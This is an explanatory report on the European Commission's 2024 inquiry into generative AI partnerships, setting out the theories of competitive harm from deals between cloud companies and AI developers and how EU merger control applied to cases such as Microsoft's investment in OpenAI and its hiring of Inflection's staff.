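# The European Commission's 2024 inquiry into competition and generative AI partnerships

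## What did the Commission ask in 2024, and under which powers?

On 9 January 2024 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, opened an inquiry into competition in generative artificial intelligence, which produces text, images, sound or video in response to prompts. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know why large technology companies were investing in small AI developers and how those investments would affect competition. DG Competition, the department that enforces EU competition law, ran the inquiry. It invited written contributions from the public, held a workshop in Brussels on 28 June and published a staff policy brief on 19 September. A consultation on virtual worlds, which are persistent and immersive digital environments, ran on the same timetable.

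### The supply chain and the need for money

Generative AI reaches users through a chain of separate businesses. Chip makers such as Nvidia supply specialised processors, which cloud companies install in data centres to rent out computing power. AI developers combine that computing power with large amounts of data, some of it licensed from publishers, and the work of scarce specialist engineers to train foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, on which many applications can be built. Companies then build these models into chatbots, office software and phone assistants. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), the staff brief that came out of the inquiry, treats the whole chain as the generative AI sector and leaves open whether each link is a separate market.

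Training a leading generative AI model is expensive. When Kowalski and colleagues wrote, one of Nvidia's H100 chips reportedly sold for up to 30,000 or 40,000 dollars, and a developer needed thousands of them. At the end of 2023, buyers had waited nearly twelve months for delivery. Running a trained model also costs money, since every answer to a prompt uses computing power. A start-up with good engineers but little capital therefore had a reason to approach a company that already owned data centres.

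The usual result was a partnership, a deal in which a large technology company gives an AI developer money, computing power or distribution in return for rights such as access to its technology. The brief gives the examples of Microsoft with OpenAI, Microsoft with the French developer Mistral AI, and Amazon with Anthropic. Citing press reports, it describes these deals as exchanges of computing capacity at cost for access to the start-up's technology and intellectual property. The OpenAI deal drew the most attention. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, put Microsoft's investment at 13 billion dollars in a speech that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft built OpenAI's services into its own products.

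### Three legal tools

The Commission's oldest powers come from the EU treaty's antitrust rules, Articles 101 and 102. The Commission summarises Article 101 as prohibiting agreements between independent companies that restrict competition, and Article 102 as prohibiting a company with a dominant position from abusing it. A contract between a cloud company and a developer is an agreement, so Article 101 can apply even if neither side is dominant, whereas Article 102 applies only once the Commission has shown dominance.

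A company is dominant when it has enough economic strength to act largely without regard to its competitors, its customers and, ultimately, consumers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) treat a market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as enough by itself to show dominance, except in exceptional circumstances. Dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. The Commission adopted these guidelines two years after the inquiry, but the definition of dominance comes from a 1978 court judgment and so also applied in 2024.

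The test for dominance is harder to apply to AI than the percentages suggest. The Commission warns that high market shares may prove short-lived in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles. Many foundation models did not yet earn much in 2024, so revenue was a poor measure of market strength, and Kowalski and colleagues proposed counting users, downloads or the volume of text processed instead. It is much easier to show that a company is dominant in an established market, such as internet search, and then ask whether it is using that position to get ahead in AI.

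Dominance is legal, but according to the European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021), a dominant company has a special responsibility not to distort competition and risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it does. The abuse most relevant to AI partnerships is foreclosure, or conduct that shuts rivals out of inputs or customers they need to compete. A cloud company might deny computing power to a developer whose model competes with its own, or a model supplier might keep rivals from reaching users through phone makers. The 2026 guidelines define "exclusionary effects" broadly, so raising barriers to entry or limiting a rival's growth can be enough. The Commission must generally show that the conduct is capable of such effects and that they are more than hypothetical, but it need not wait until a rival has left the market.

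Merger control instead examines changes in who controls a business, normally before they take effect. The EU Merger Regulation lets the Commission review a concentration, meaning a merger, acquisition or other lasting change in control, if the companies' turnover passes set thresholds. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company. An investment of any size can therefore escape review if it gives the investor no control or if the companies' turnover is too small. The Commission published new draft merger guidelines on 30 April 2026, but as MLex (2026) reported, the regulation that gives it the power of review has not changed.

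The newest tool is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes fixed duties on designated large platforms, called gatekeepers. These duties apply to a closed list of "core platform services", which does not include generative AI. Kowalski and colleagues explain two ways that generative AI can still come under the act. An AI company might offer a listed service and grow large enough for designation, or a gatekeeper might build AI into a service that the Commission has already designated, such as a search engine or an operating system. The DMA's advantage is speed. Teresa Ribera, who now holds the competition portfolio, said in September 2026 that traditional enforcement "could sometimes come late" in digital markets, in a speech excerpted by the European Commission. But the act does not cover a developer or cloud company that falls outside the designations.

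### What the Commission set in motion in January

The European Commission's *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024) announced the public consultation and two other pieces of work. The Commission was examining some of the agreements between large digital companies and AI developers to find out how they affected the market. It was also checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under the EU Merger Regulation, and by June it had closed that check without finding that Microsoft had lasting control of OpenAI.

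Responding to the consultation was voluntary, but the examination of agreements had legal force behind it. The antitrust rules allow the Commission to send a request for information, a formal demand that a company answer questions or supply documents, and it sent several to large digital companies during the inquiry. The OpenAI check concerned one legal question about one relationship. The January announcement did not mention the DMA, though Vestager and her staff later discussed it at length.

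The Commission opened the inquiry before anyone had shown any harm, and its call, *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI*, explains why. Digital markets can "tip" towards one supplier, partly through network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. Entrenched positions are then difficult to undo. Vestager made the same argument more bluntly at the workshop, saying that search, e-commerce and social networks were already "almost monopolized" and that she did not want to repeat the mistakes that had led there.

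### The twelve questions

The call put twelve questions on generative AI, "for orientation only", and contributors could answer whichever they liked.

Four of the questions concern the basic economics of the market. The Commission asked which inputs a company needs to build and distribute a generative AI system (question 1), what keeps new companies out or stops small ones from growing (question 2), what makes a company succeed (question 3), and how AI systems will earn money and which components will bring in most of it (question 5). Question 5 also bears on partnerships, because a cloud company has reason to fund developers as future customers if it expects the profits to lie in computing power, and to want a share of their technology if it expects the profits to lie in models.

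In questions 6 to 8, the Commission asked about factors that might make the market more or less open: whether open-source models, which outsiders can reuse and adapt, compete effectively with proprietary ones, what role data plays, and whether competition suffers if components from different suppliers do not work together. In question 4, it asked more generally which competition problems are likely to emerge. In questions 11 and 12, it asked whether generative AI will require changes to EU antitrust concepts or to the Commission's methods of investigation.

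The remaining questions, 9 and 10, come closest to the partnerships. Question 9 asks whether vertically integrated companies, those that provide several components along the chain, have an advantage over others. In practice, this concerns Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Kowalski and colleagues cite as examples of companies that sell cloud services, own foundation models and supply finished applications. A developer that rents computing power from one of them is buying from a competitor. Whether that is a problem depends on the terms. The Commission asked about the advantage without assuming it was unfair.

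In Question 10, the Commission asked why large companies invest in or acquire small providers of AI systems and components, and how these deals will affect competition. It makes sense to ask about the reasons first, because a company might buy the same shares to win a large cloud customer or to neutralise a future rival, and the effects would probably differ. But the question is very broad. It groups investments with acquisitions, although the Merger Regulation treats them differently unless the investment brings control. It does not mention exclusivity terms, which bind a party to deal with only one supplier, customer or partner, and which became central to the Commission's later thinking. The Commission's questions on virtual worlds include no equivalent, which suggests that it already saw investment in small developers as a particular feature of AI.

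Question 10 also did not mention hiring, and contributors who met the deadline of 11 March 2024 wrote before the best-known acqui-hire became public. In an acqui-hire, a company hires all or nearly all of another company's key staff instead of buying the company. Eight days after the deadline, the AI developer Inflection announced a change of direction as Microsoft hired most of its staff. The brief's account of that case relies on information from the two companies and on Inflection's announcement.

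### Who answered and who spoke

DG Competition received about 120 contributions on generative AI and just over 50 on virtual worlds. Most of those on generative AI came from companies or business representatives, and the rest came from academics, policy groups, competition authorities and regulators, civil society, other government bodies and law firms. Some contributors had a general interest in the technology rather than a stake in any partnership. For example, *Competition in ‘virtual worlds’ and generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by the games industry's trade association, Video Games Europe, is a single reply to both calls.

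A consultation like this is a useful way to gather arguments, but it gives a poor measure of how widely people hold them. Contributors decided for themselves whether to respond, and many had a financial interest in the outcome. Kowalski and colleagues report what "some respondents" or "stakeholders" believed without giving a tally, so the 120 contributions should not be read as a poll.

The workshop followed on 28 June. The fullest account is *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, by the lawyer Ingrid Vandenborre. Vestager spoke, as did Olivier Guersent, the head of DG Competition, and Benoît Cœuré, the president of the French competition authority. There were three panels, one on virtual worlds and two on generative AI.

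The speakers on the panel about how companies compete in generative AI were Dominique Costesec, senior competition counsel at Google; Blanche Savary de Beauregard, general counsel of Mistral AI; Thomas Senderovitz of the drug maker Novo Nordisk; and Stefan Wagenpfeil, a professor of software engineering. The speakers on the other AI panel, about enforcement, were Ana Sofia Rodrigues and András Tóth, from the Portuguese and Hungarian competition authorities; the competition lawyer Alex Stratakis; and Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies. DG Competition officials moderated both panels.

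Neither AI panel included anyone from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon or Anthropic, or from a consumer organisation, although the call had invited consumer organisations to contribute. Mistral AI had its own partnership with Microsoft. Vandenborre reports that the panellists agreed on the value of partnerships, but their agreement is better evidence of what a developer and a large technology company were willing to say in public than of whether the deals were harmless.

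Other authorities were working on the same questions. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had reported on foundation models in September 2023, and the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024. The French Autorité de la concurrence called in an opinion in June for greater transparency about investments by digital giants. On 23 July the heads of the EU, UK and two US authorities signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). It warned that large firms could use partnerships to "undermine or coopt competitive threats" but left each authority to make its own decisions under its own law.

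### The standing of the September brief

The brief's three named authors, Klaus Kowalski, Cristina Volpin and Zsolt Zombori, are all from the DG Competition directorate that deals with information technology, communication and media. The European Commission's *Competition Policy Brief* page describes the series as occasional papers by staff. The authors drew on the contributions and the workshop and, for generative AI, also on interviews and what they call parallel market investigations. The Commission published the contributions and a recording of the workshop, so outsiders can check these, but they have to take the interviews and investigations largely on trust.

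The brief's first page carries a disclaimer that the content does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position. The notice of publication, the European Commission's *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024), goes further and states that the brief does not represent a position taken by the Commission. By contrast, the Commission adopted the Article 102 guidelines of 2026 as an institution. Those guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission must give reasons if it departs from them in a particular case, which it does not have to do when it departs from a staff paper.

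Still, some passages in the brief carry more authority than the private opinion of three officials, because they report what the Commission had already decided or was already investigating. They include the Commission's view that the Microsoft–Inflection deal amounted to a concentration, which it had stated in a press release the day before. By contrast, the officials describe their list of ways in which AI companies might harm competition as non-exhaustive, and offer it as possible starting points for cases that the Commission had yet to bring.

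## How can a partnership with an AI developer harm or help competition?

A partnership can strengthen competition by giving a small developer resources it could not otherwise afford. It can weaken competition if other developers then struggle to get those resources, or if the developer and its investor stop competing with each other. The outcome depends largely on how scarce the resources are and what each side promises the other.

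### The scarce inputs

Kowalski and colleagues identify data, specialised chips, cloud capacity and skilled staff as the inputs that can hold a developer back. Of these, chips were the most clearly scarce. According to the brief, the wait for an Nvidia H100 fell from nearly twelve months at the end of 2023 to three or four months, though a press report it cites put the wait at 8 to 12 weeks as early as April 2024. Prices stayed high. These figures describe 2024 and don't indicate supply in late 2026. If a large company reserves the available chips for its partner, a rival has to wait for new ones, and a twelve-month wait sets it back far more than a three-month one.

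A developer that rents chips from a cloud company may find it hard to leave. Cloud companies offer credits and discounts for committed spending, and software built for one cloud may not run easily on another. Public supercomputers give some relief, and the EU's joint computing programme had deployed eight by September 2024. But a group of civil society organisations pointed out in a submission to the Commission, available from the AI Now Institute, that a developer can train a model on a public machine but still needs somewhere to run it for customers.

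Data can be expensive too. Google agreed to pay the online forum Reddit 60 million dollars a year for access to its data, according to *Generative artificial intelligence*, the French Autorité de la concurrence's summary of its June 2024 opinion. Kowalski and colleagues considered the cost of such licences a significant barrier for start-ups not backed by a large platform. Data generated by models could not fully replace real data.

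Start-ups can offer shares to attract engineers but struggle to match the salaries at large companies, especially American ones. The consultation did not find widespread use of non-compete clauses, so engineers could generally change employers. This makes it easier for start-ups to recruit, but also for large companies to hire away a start-up's whole team.

### What the contracts contained

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) legally required Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide agreements and internal documents. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers three partnerships but omits many names and figures to protect business secrets.

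According to public reports that FTC staff compiled, Microsoft had invested 13.75 billion dollars in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested 8 billion and Google 2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of this money was due to return to the investors. Anthropic had committed to spend at least 4 billion dollars on Amazon's cloud and at least 3 billion on Google's, and OpenAI had committed billions to Microsoft's. The staff called this "circular spending". It reduces the investor's risk, because the investor is partly investing its own computing power. It also prevents the developer from spending all of the investment wherever computing is cheapest.

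The investors received equity and rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they also received consultation rights, exclusivity and parity terms. Parity terms entitle an investor to treatment as good as the developer gives its other partners or its own customers. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before the model reached the investor's cloud, so it could not use early access to draw customers away from the investor. In return, developers received technical help, access to business customers and discounts on computing, some much larger than certain publicly advertised discounts.

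FTC staff did not assess whether the contracts were legal or measure their effect on competition, but they included a section on possible effects. FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented from that section, calling it speculation, though he said the company documents had provided valuable insights. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the companies agreed and why, but weaker evidence of what happened to their rivals.

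### Five theories of harm

A theory of harm is a reasoned explanation of how a particular deal or practice would damage competition. Kowalski and colleagues list five and give examples for only the first two.

The brief's list of possible harms begins with restricted access to inputs. A large company might reserve its computing power for one developer, offer others worse terms or refuse to supply its competitors. Those competitors then train their models later, pay more or settle for weaker ones. An exclusive licence for specialised data could have the same effect within one field, such as medicine or finance. In predatory hiring, a dominant company removes a rival from the market without buying it by hiring its key staff. The brief cites Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's employees as an example of hiring on this scale, but does not call it predatory.

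The shortage this theory depends on was real in 2023. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed short bursts of computing power but could not commit to long contracts. This does not show that the company withheld capacity to protect its partner, because a supplier that preferred large, reliable customers would also have left these start-ups waiting.

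The brief then covers leveraging, which means using strength in one market to gain an advantage in another. A cloud company that sells many developers' models on its marketplace might display its own more prominently. A company might also tie its search engine to its AI model, so that people who want one have to take the other. In both cases, a rival can lose customers even if its model is better. The Commission has already acted against both practices, against self-preferencing in its Google Shopping case and against tying in its Google Android case.

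The third concern is cooperation between competitors. Cloud companies often sell models that compete with those of the developers they fund, so a partnership may give the two sides less reason to compete hard and may let them learn each other's secrets. FTC staff found that one investor saw its partner's weekly revenue data, and that at least one investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Such information also has legitimate uses. One cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" that helped it see what AI infrastructure it would need to build. The risk to competition depends on whether this information also reaches the people who design and price the investor's competing models.

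A margin squeeze occurs when a company sells an input to its rivals at a price so close to the price of its own finished product that they cannot make a profit. Suppose a cloud company charges a rival developer €8 for the computing needed to serve one chatbot user for a month, and sells its own chatbot for €10 a month. If the rival matches that price and has €3 of other costs per user, it loses €1 a month on each user, even if it is as efficient as the cloud company. The cloud company can accept a low margin on its chatbot because it also profits from the computing. A partnership that includes discounts on computing may protect one developer from this squeeze while leaving others exposed.

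The last theory concerns acquisitions that eliminate a young competitor. In a killer acquisition, the buyer shuts down the product it bought. In a reverse killer acquisition, the buyer abandons its own competing project and relies on the one it bought. The brief mentions both only in connection with acquisitions, but an investment without control could also lead the investor to abandon its own project. FTC staff found that executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI, given their investment in a developer. But another document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model became competitive, so an investment can also help to create a competitor.

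### Measuring market strength without revenue

Where a theory of harm depends on dominance, as a refusal to supply does, the Commission needs a way to calculate market shares. In place of revenue, Kowalski and colleagues proposed four kinds of measure:

- the number of users, interactions or tokens processed, a token being a small unit of data such as part of a word;
- the cost and power of the computing used to run the model;
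- purchases or downloads, including, for open-source models, the number of new models that others have derived from them;
- API calls, which are requests that other companies' software sends to the model.

These measures can give very different rankings. A free chatbot may have millions of users who each ask short questions, while a coding tool has fewer users but processes far more tokens. A company can download an open-source model once and run it constantly on its own computers, where the developer cannot count its use. An authority would therefore need to choose a measure that fits the product and the alleged harm. Kowalski and colleagues also warn that a share of one market may not fully reflect the strength of a company with an ecosystem, meaning a group of connected products that each bring customers to the others.

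### The benefits, and why exclusivity matters

The brief lists three possible benefits of partnerships alongside the five theories of harm. Companies can combine complementary skills and assets to create something that would not otherwise exist. They can spread technical expertise across the market, which may lead to further innovation. When an input is scarce, they can reduce costs or dependence on a supplier, which may increase supply.

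The FTC's evidence offers some support for these benefits. In 2020, Microsoft said the supercomputer it had built for OpenAI was one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed in the world. Cloud companies also worked with developers to improve their own AI chips, and at least one participant estimated that this had improved the chips' performance for their price. If those chips become a good alternative to Nvidia's, other cloud customers could also benefit.

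Kowalski and colleagues argue that a partnership's effect on competition depends largely on whether it is exclusive. They write that partnerships can be pro-competitive "when not granting exclusivity rights", but they do not claim that every exclusive deal is harmful or every other deal harmless. A Commission speech republished by IEU Monitoring similarly described merger review as unnecessary as long as a developer stayed independent and could choose additional partners.

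This emphasis is justified because most of the benefits do not depend on exclusivity. A start-up can use an investor's computing power and still be free to buy more elsewhere. An investor might want exclusivity to guarantee a customer before it builds an expensive data centre, but this argument is weaker during a shortage, when other customers are easier to find. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner could not pay. The argument would be stronger if there were a surplus of chips and no other customer for them.

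### An invented example

Suppose a cloud company called Alder invests €1 billion in a developer called Birch. Birch receives €300 million in cash and €700 million in computing credits, which it can spend only with Alder. It also promises to use no other cloud. Alder reserves some of its chips for Birch. The region has 100,000 suitable chips, and a rival developer, Cedar, needs to rent 4,000 of them to train its next model.

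Whether Alder's deal with Birch forecloses Cedar depends on how many chips are left for Cedar to rent. If Alder reserves 5,000 chips for Birch and other cloud companies have 10,000 to spare, Cedar can rent what it needs and is not foreclosed. If Alder instead owns 60,000 chips, reserves 50,000 for Birch and uses the rest itself, Cedar can still train its model if the other companies have 10,000 free, although it may pay more because it has fewer suppliers. If they have only 2,000 free, Cedar cannot train on schedule.

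The harm also depends on how long the chip shortage lasts. If other cloud companies install new chips within three months, Cedar suffers a short delay. If new chips take a year to arrive and Alder keeps taking most of them under a five-year contract, Cedar may miss a generation of models and lose the customers it would have won. Cedar might avoid this by training a smaller model or adapting an open-source one, but only if customers accept the result as a real substitute.

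Birch's promise to use no other cloud affects Alder's competitors in cloud computing. They will barely notice if Birch accounts for 2% of regional demand, but if it accounts for 30%, they may lack the large customer they need to justify building more data centres. Even if the promise lasts only a year, they may have to wait longer for Birch's business, because moving between clouds can take more than a year. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later.

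The credits can have much the same effect without any exclusivity clause. A rival cloud could offer Birch a 20% discount and still lose its business, because Birch already has €700 million of credits that it cannot spend elsewhere. French law limits how long cloud credits can last and bans exclusivity conditions on them, according to the Autorité de la concurrence (2025), which found no equivalent rule at EU level. Without such a rule, an authority has to examine spare capacity, alternatives and duration case by case.

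### Minority stakes

Kowalski and colleagues discuss "investments and partnerships" without singling out minority stakes. At the Brussels workshop, it was Benoît Cœuré, the head of the French authority, who explicitly discussed minority investments. Vandenborre reports that Cœuré considered such deals normal in a developing sector but warned that some could weaken competition or lock companies in. In its opinion, the French authority adds that these deals can increase market transparency, which can help competitors to coordinate. It also complains that authorities often cannot see the terms clearly enough to judge the deals.

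A small stake can fall under the antitrust rules even if it does not give the investor control. The French authority relies on the 1987 Philip Morris judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that buying shares in a competitor is not anticompetitive in itself but can become so if the investor uses them to influence the competitor's commercial conduct. The court saw a particular risk where the deal also provides for commercial cooperation or gives the investor a way to take control later. It set out this test but dismissed the challenge in that case. Many AI partnerships combine shares with cooperation on computing and products, which is the kind of arrangement that concerned the court.

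The authority also considers cases where several large companies invest in the same developer, as Amazon and Google did with Anthropic. Such investors could be collectively dominant if they are linked and act in a common way on the market. Investing in the same developer would not be enough to prove this, and collective dominance is illegal only if the companies abuse it.

### The dispute among contributors

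The civil society organisations argued that partnerships can reduce competition whether or not they legally count as mergers. A developer that competes too aggressively with its investor risks losing money and computing power, and an investor that does the same to its developer damages its own investment. This reasoning is sound even if the investor does not control the developer, but its strength depends on the size of the stake and how easily the developer could find another backer, and the organisations measured neither. They acknowledged that some of the harms "remain hypothetical" and relied on the past conduct of large digital companies.

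The FTC documents, which appeared later, only partly support this argument. The executives who did not want to spend twice on generative AI had the incentive the organisations described. But one cloud company noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it, so some rivalry survived in at least one partnership.

CCIA Europe, a trade body for technology companies, was far more optimistic. Its *Call for Contributions on Generative AI and Competition* (2024) describes a diverse market with many new entrants, no evident competition problems and no immediate signs that developers lacked access to inputs. It calls new legislation or regulation premature. The claim about inputs is hard to reconcile with the waiting times of late 2023, although these had begun to fall by March 2024, when CCIA Europe wrote. The number of new entrants is also weak evidence about partnerships, because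 many start-ups can enter a market and still depend on the same few cloud companies.

A study that CCIA Europe commissioned from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics was more cautious about partnerships than CCIA Europe's general message. According to CCIA Europe, the consultants concluded that partnerships between large cloud companies and start-ups serve an important purpose but "need to be carefully assessed". They saw a particular risk where a company with market power combined a partnership with leveraging. CCIA Europe and the civil society organisations therefore disagreed less than it first appears. CCIA Europe opposed new rules but accepted that authorities could use existing ones if problems emerged, while the organisations wanted authorities to enforce competition rules early and firmly.

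At the workshop, the panel that included Google and Mistral AI warned that over-enforcement could deter large companies from funding start-ups. Vestager agreed that partnerships generally helped competition but said they could sometimes entrench a company's position. The panel's warning is plausible, since an investor will pay less for a deal that an authority may later undo, but it is less convincing as a defence of exclusivity. Amazon and Google each invested billions in Anthropic knowing that the other was also a partner, so large investors do not always insist on exclusivity.

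The speakers on enforcement discussed the opposite danger, that authorities might do too little. One asked whether authorities should judge AI mergers by a "balance of harms" instead of a "balance of probabilities". An authority would then weigh how serious a harm could be as well as how likely it was, and might block a deal that would probably be harmless if it carried a small risk of lasting dominance. This standard would protect more young competitors but also block more harmless deals, which the developers and their investors feared.

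## When does an investment or a mass hiring count as a merger?

The EU Merger Regulation covers deals that bring a lasting change of control and involve companies with sufficient turnover, and AI deals often fail one of these conditions. Large technology companies have often bought stakes in developers without taking control, and many of the developers small enough to buy outright earn too little to meet the turnover thresholds. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, the Commission had to decide whether a company can take over a business by hiring its staff instead of buying it.

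### What counts as control

Under Article 3 of the regulation, a company can gain control through shares, assets, contracts or any other means that let it exercise decisive influence, even if it never uses that influence. An investor with more than half the votes normally has control. A smaller shareholder can also have control, for example if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers, or if so few other shareholders vote that it regularly has a majority at meetings.

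Under a 2008 Commission notice, a supplier can also, in exceptional cases, control a customer that depends on it economically, if very important long-term supply contracts or credit are combined with structural links such as shares. Some AI partnerships resemble this arrangement, and a developer that gets its money and all its computing power from one cloud company might come close to meeting the test. But the cloud company would have to be able to decide the developer's strategy, and being able to make some of the developer's choices expensive would not be enough.

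The regulation does not cover stakes that fall short of control. When the Commission blocked Ryanair's takeover of a rival airline, Aer Lingus, in 2007, it therefore could not make Ryanair sell the minority stake it had already bought, which later reached almost 30%. UK merger law also covers weaker forms of influence, so in 2013 the UK authority was able to order Ryanair to cut the stake to 5%.

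In July 2014 the Commission proposed to close this gap. A company would have had to inform the Commission when it bought a stake of about 20% or more in a competitor, supplier or customer, or a stake between 5% and 20% that came with extra influence, such as a board seat or access to sensitive information. The Commission could then have chosen which purchases to investigate. Vestager, who became competition commissioner that November, said in 2015 that the concerns did not seem to justify the administrative burden, and the Commission never turned the plan into a legislative proposal. Such a law might have let the Commission examine the stakes that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic without first proving control, provided the turnover thresholds were also met. It now has to rely on the antitrust rules for stakes like these.

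### Microsoft and OpenAI

The size of Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI was not enough to determine whether Microsoft controlled the company. In the June 2024 speech republished by IEU Monitoring, Vestager named two events that had prompted the Commission's check. Microsoft and OpenAI made a new investment deal in January 2023. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon took him back, after which Microsoft gained an observer on the board. An observer can normally attend meetings but not vote.

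Vestager said that "after a thorough review" the Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. Three months later, Kowalski and colleagues wrote more cautiously that this "was preliminarily concluded" and that DG Competition was keeping the partnership under close scrutiny. The Commission remained free to look again if the relationship changed, because neither statement was a formal clearance.

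Neither statement explained the conclusion either, and the events of November 2023 offer evidence both for and against Microsoft's control of OpenAI. The board dismissed Altman without asking Microsoft, which would be surprising if Microsoft controlled the company. But within days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, and the board had given way. That gave Microsoft a great deal of leverage, but it depended on the employees' threat during a crisis, and it is hard to see it as a lasting power to decide OpenAI's strategy.

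The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, under a broader test than the EU's. In UK law, a merger can arise from "material influence", which is weaker than control, and a later move from material influence to actual control counts as a new merger. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI's policy in 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review. It was also too late to act on the 2019 change, because UK law generally gives the CMA four months after a completed deal becomes public. The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

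The Commission's and the CMA's findings are compatible, because Microsoft could have had real influence over OpenAI, as the CMA found, without the decisive influence that EU law requires for a merger. The question of control may return, since Microsoft received a stake of about 27% when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A stake of that size gives control only in combination with something else, such as veto rights or the absence of other active shareholders.

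### The turnover thresholds

Even a clear change of control must meet one of two turnover tests. In an acquisition, the tests normally apply to the buyer, including its whole group, and the business it is buying.

- **Main test:** the companies together have worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them each have turnover above €250 million in the EU.
- **Alternative test:** the companies together have worldwide turnover above €2.5 billion, and at least two of them each have more than €100 million in the EU. In each of at least three member states, their combined turnover must also exceed €100 million, and at least two of them must each have more than €25 million.

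A deal fails both tests if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in one and the same member state.

A very large buyer cannot meet the thresholds alone, because at least two companies must have substantial sales in the EU. For example, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. Hugging Face's annual revenue was reportedly about $150 million, or €130 million at an exchange rate of 1.15 dollars to the euro.

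On these figures the deal fails the main test even if all of Hugging Face's revenue came from the EU, because €130 million is less than €250 million. To pass the alternative test, Hugging Face would need to make at least 77% of its sales in the EU and more than €25 million in each of three member states, which is unlikely for a company with many American customers. The price, about 86 times annual revenue, suggests that Nvidia saw far more value in Hugging Face than its current sales reflect, but both tests measure only turnover.

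### Microsoft and Inflection

The Inflection case raised both problems, because Microsoft had not bought the company and Inflection had little turnover. Inflection had been developing its own foundation model and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan to work on its consumer AI products. It also offered jobs to most of Inflection's staff and agreed a non-exclusive licence for Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection reportedly gave up any legal claims over the hiring.

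In a September 2024 statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission said that Microsoft had obtained everything necessary to take over Inflection's position in the markets for foundation models and chatbots. Inflection had also announced that it would change its business to helping other companies build AI systems. The Commission concluded that the companies' agreements had changed the structure of the market and amounted to a concentration.

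This reasoning depends on the whole arrangement. A company does not own its engineers, who are free to change jobs, and Inflection kept its intellectual property and could license it to others. If Microsoft had hired the same engineers while Inflection rebuilt its team and went on developing Pi, it would have been much harder to argue that Inflection's market position had moved to Microsoft. Under the Commission's view, then, not every large hiring round is a merger. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they need to notify a deal, although Kowalski and colleagues point out that they can consult the Commission if they are unsure.

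The deal did not meet the EU turnover thresholds, and nobody had notified it in any member state. The Commission therefore turned to Article 22, under which member states can ask it to review a merger below the thresholds if the merger affects trade between member states and threatens to harm competition significantly in their territory. In July 2024 it decided that the deal met these conditions and invited member states to refer it. Seven did, and the Commission had until 19 September to decide whether to accept the referrals.

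On 3 September the EU's Court of Justice removed the legal basis for these requests in a ruling on an unrelated deal. The American gene-sequencing company Illumina had bought Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in Europe. France and several other countries had referred the deal to the Commission even though they could not review it under their own laws, and the Commission had prohibited it in 2022. The court held that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. It emphasised that companies must be able to predict which authorities will examine their deals, and that any change to the thresholds is up to the EU's legislators.

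All seven countries then withdrew their requests for the Commission to review the Inflection deal, and on 18 September the Commission announced that it would take no decision. It had called the deal a concentration but could not examine whether the deal harmed competition. No court has tested its view that a hiring and a licence can together amount to a merger.

The UK's CMA did review the deal's effects. It opened a merger inquiry on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September, the day after the Illumina judgment, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). The CMA treated the arrangement as a merger but found no realistic prospect that it would substantially reduce competition in the UK, where few people used Pi. This suggests that Europe may have lost little from the Commission's inability to review the deal, but it is weaker evidence about a future hiring that removes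 a stronger competitor.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, agreed with the Commission that the deal was a merger. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the hiring, the licence and the financing agreements together as a "de facto takeover". German law also has a threshold based on what a buyer pays, and Microsoft had paid more than the required €400 million. But the acquired business must also have substantial operations in Germany, and the authority found that Pi had too few German users, so it closed the case.

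The same German rule could apply to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The price is about 28 times the €400 million threshold, so whether the rule applies would depend mainly on how much business Hugging Face does in Germany. If it does enough, the Bundeskartellamt could review the purchase or ask the Commission to review it instead. The Illumina judgment would not prevent such a request, because Germany would have the power to review the deal itself.

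### Call-in powers and Nvidia's challenge

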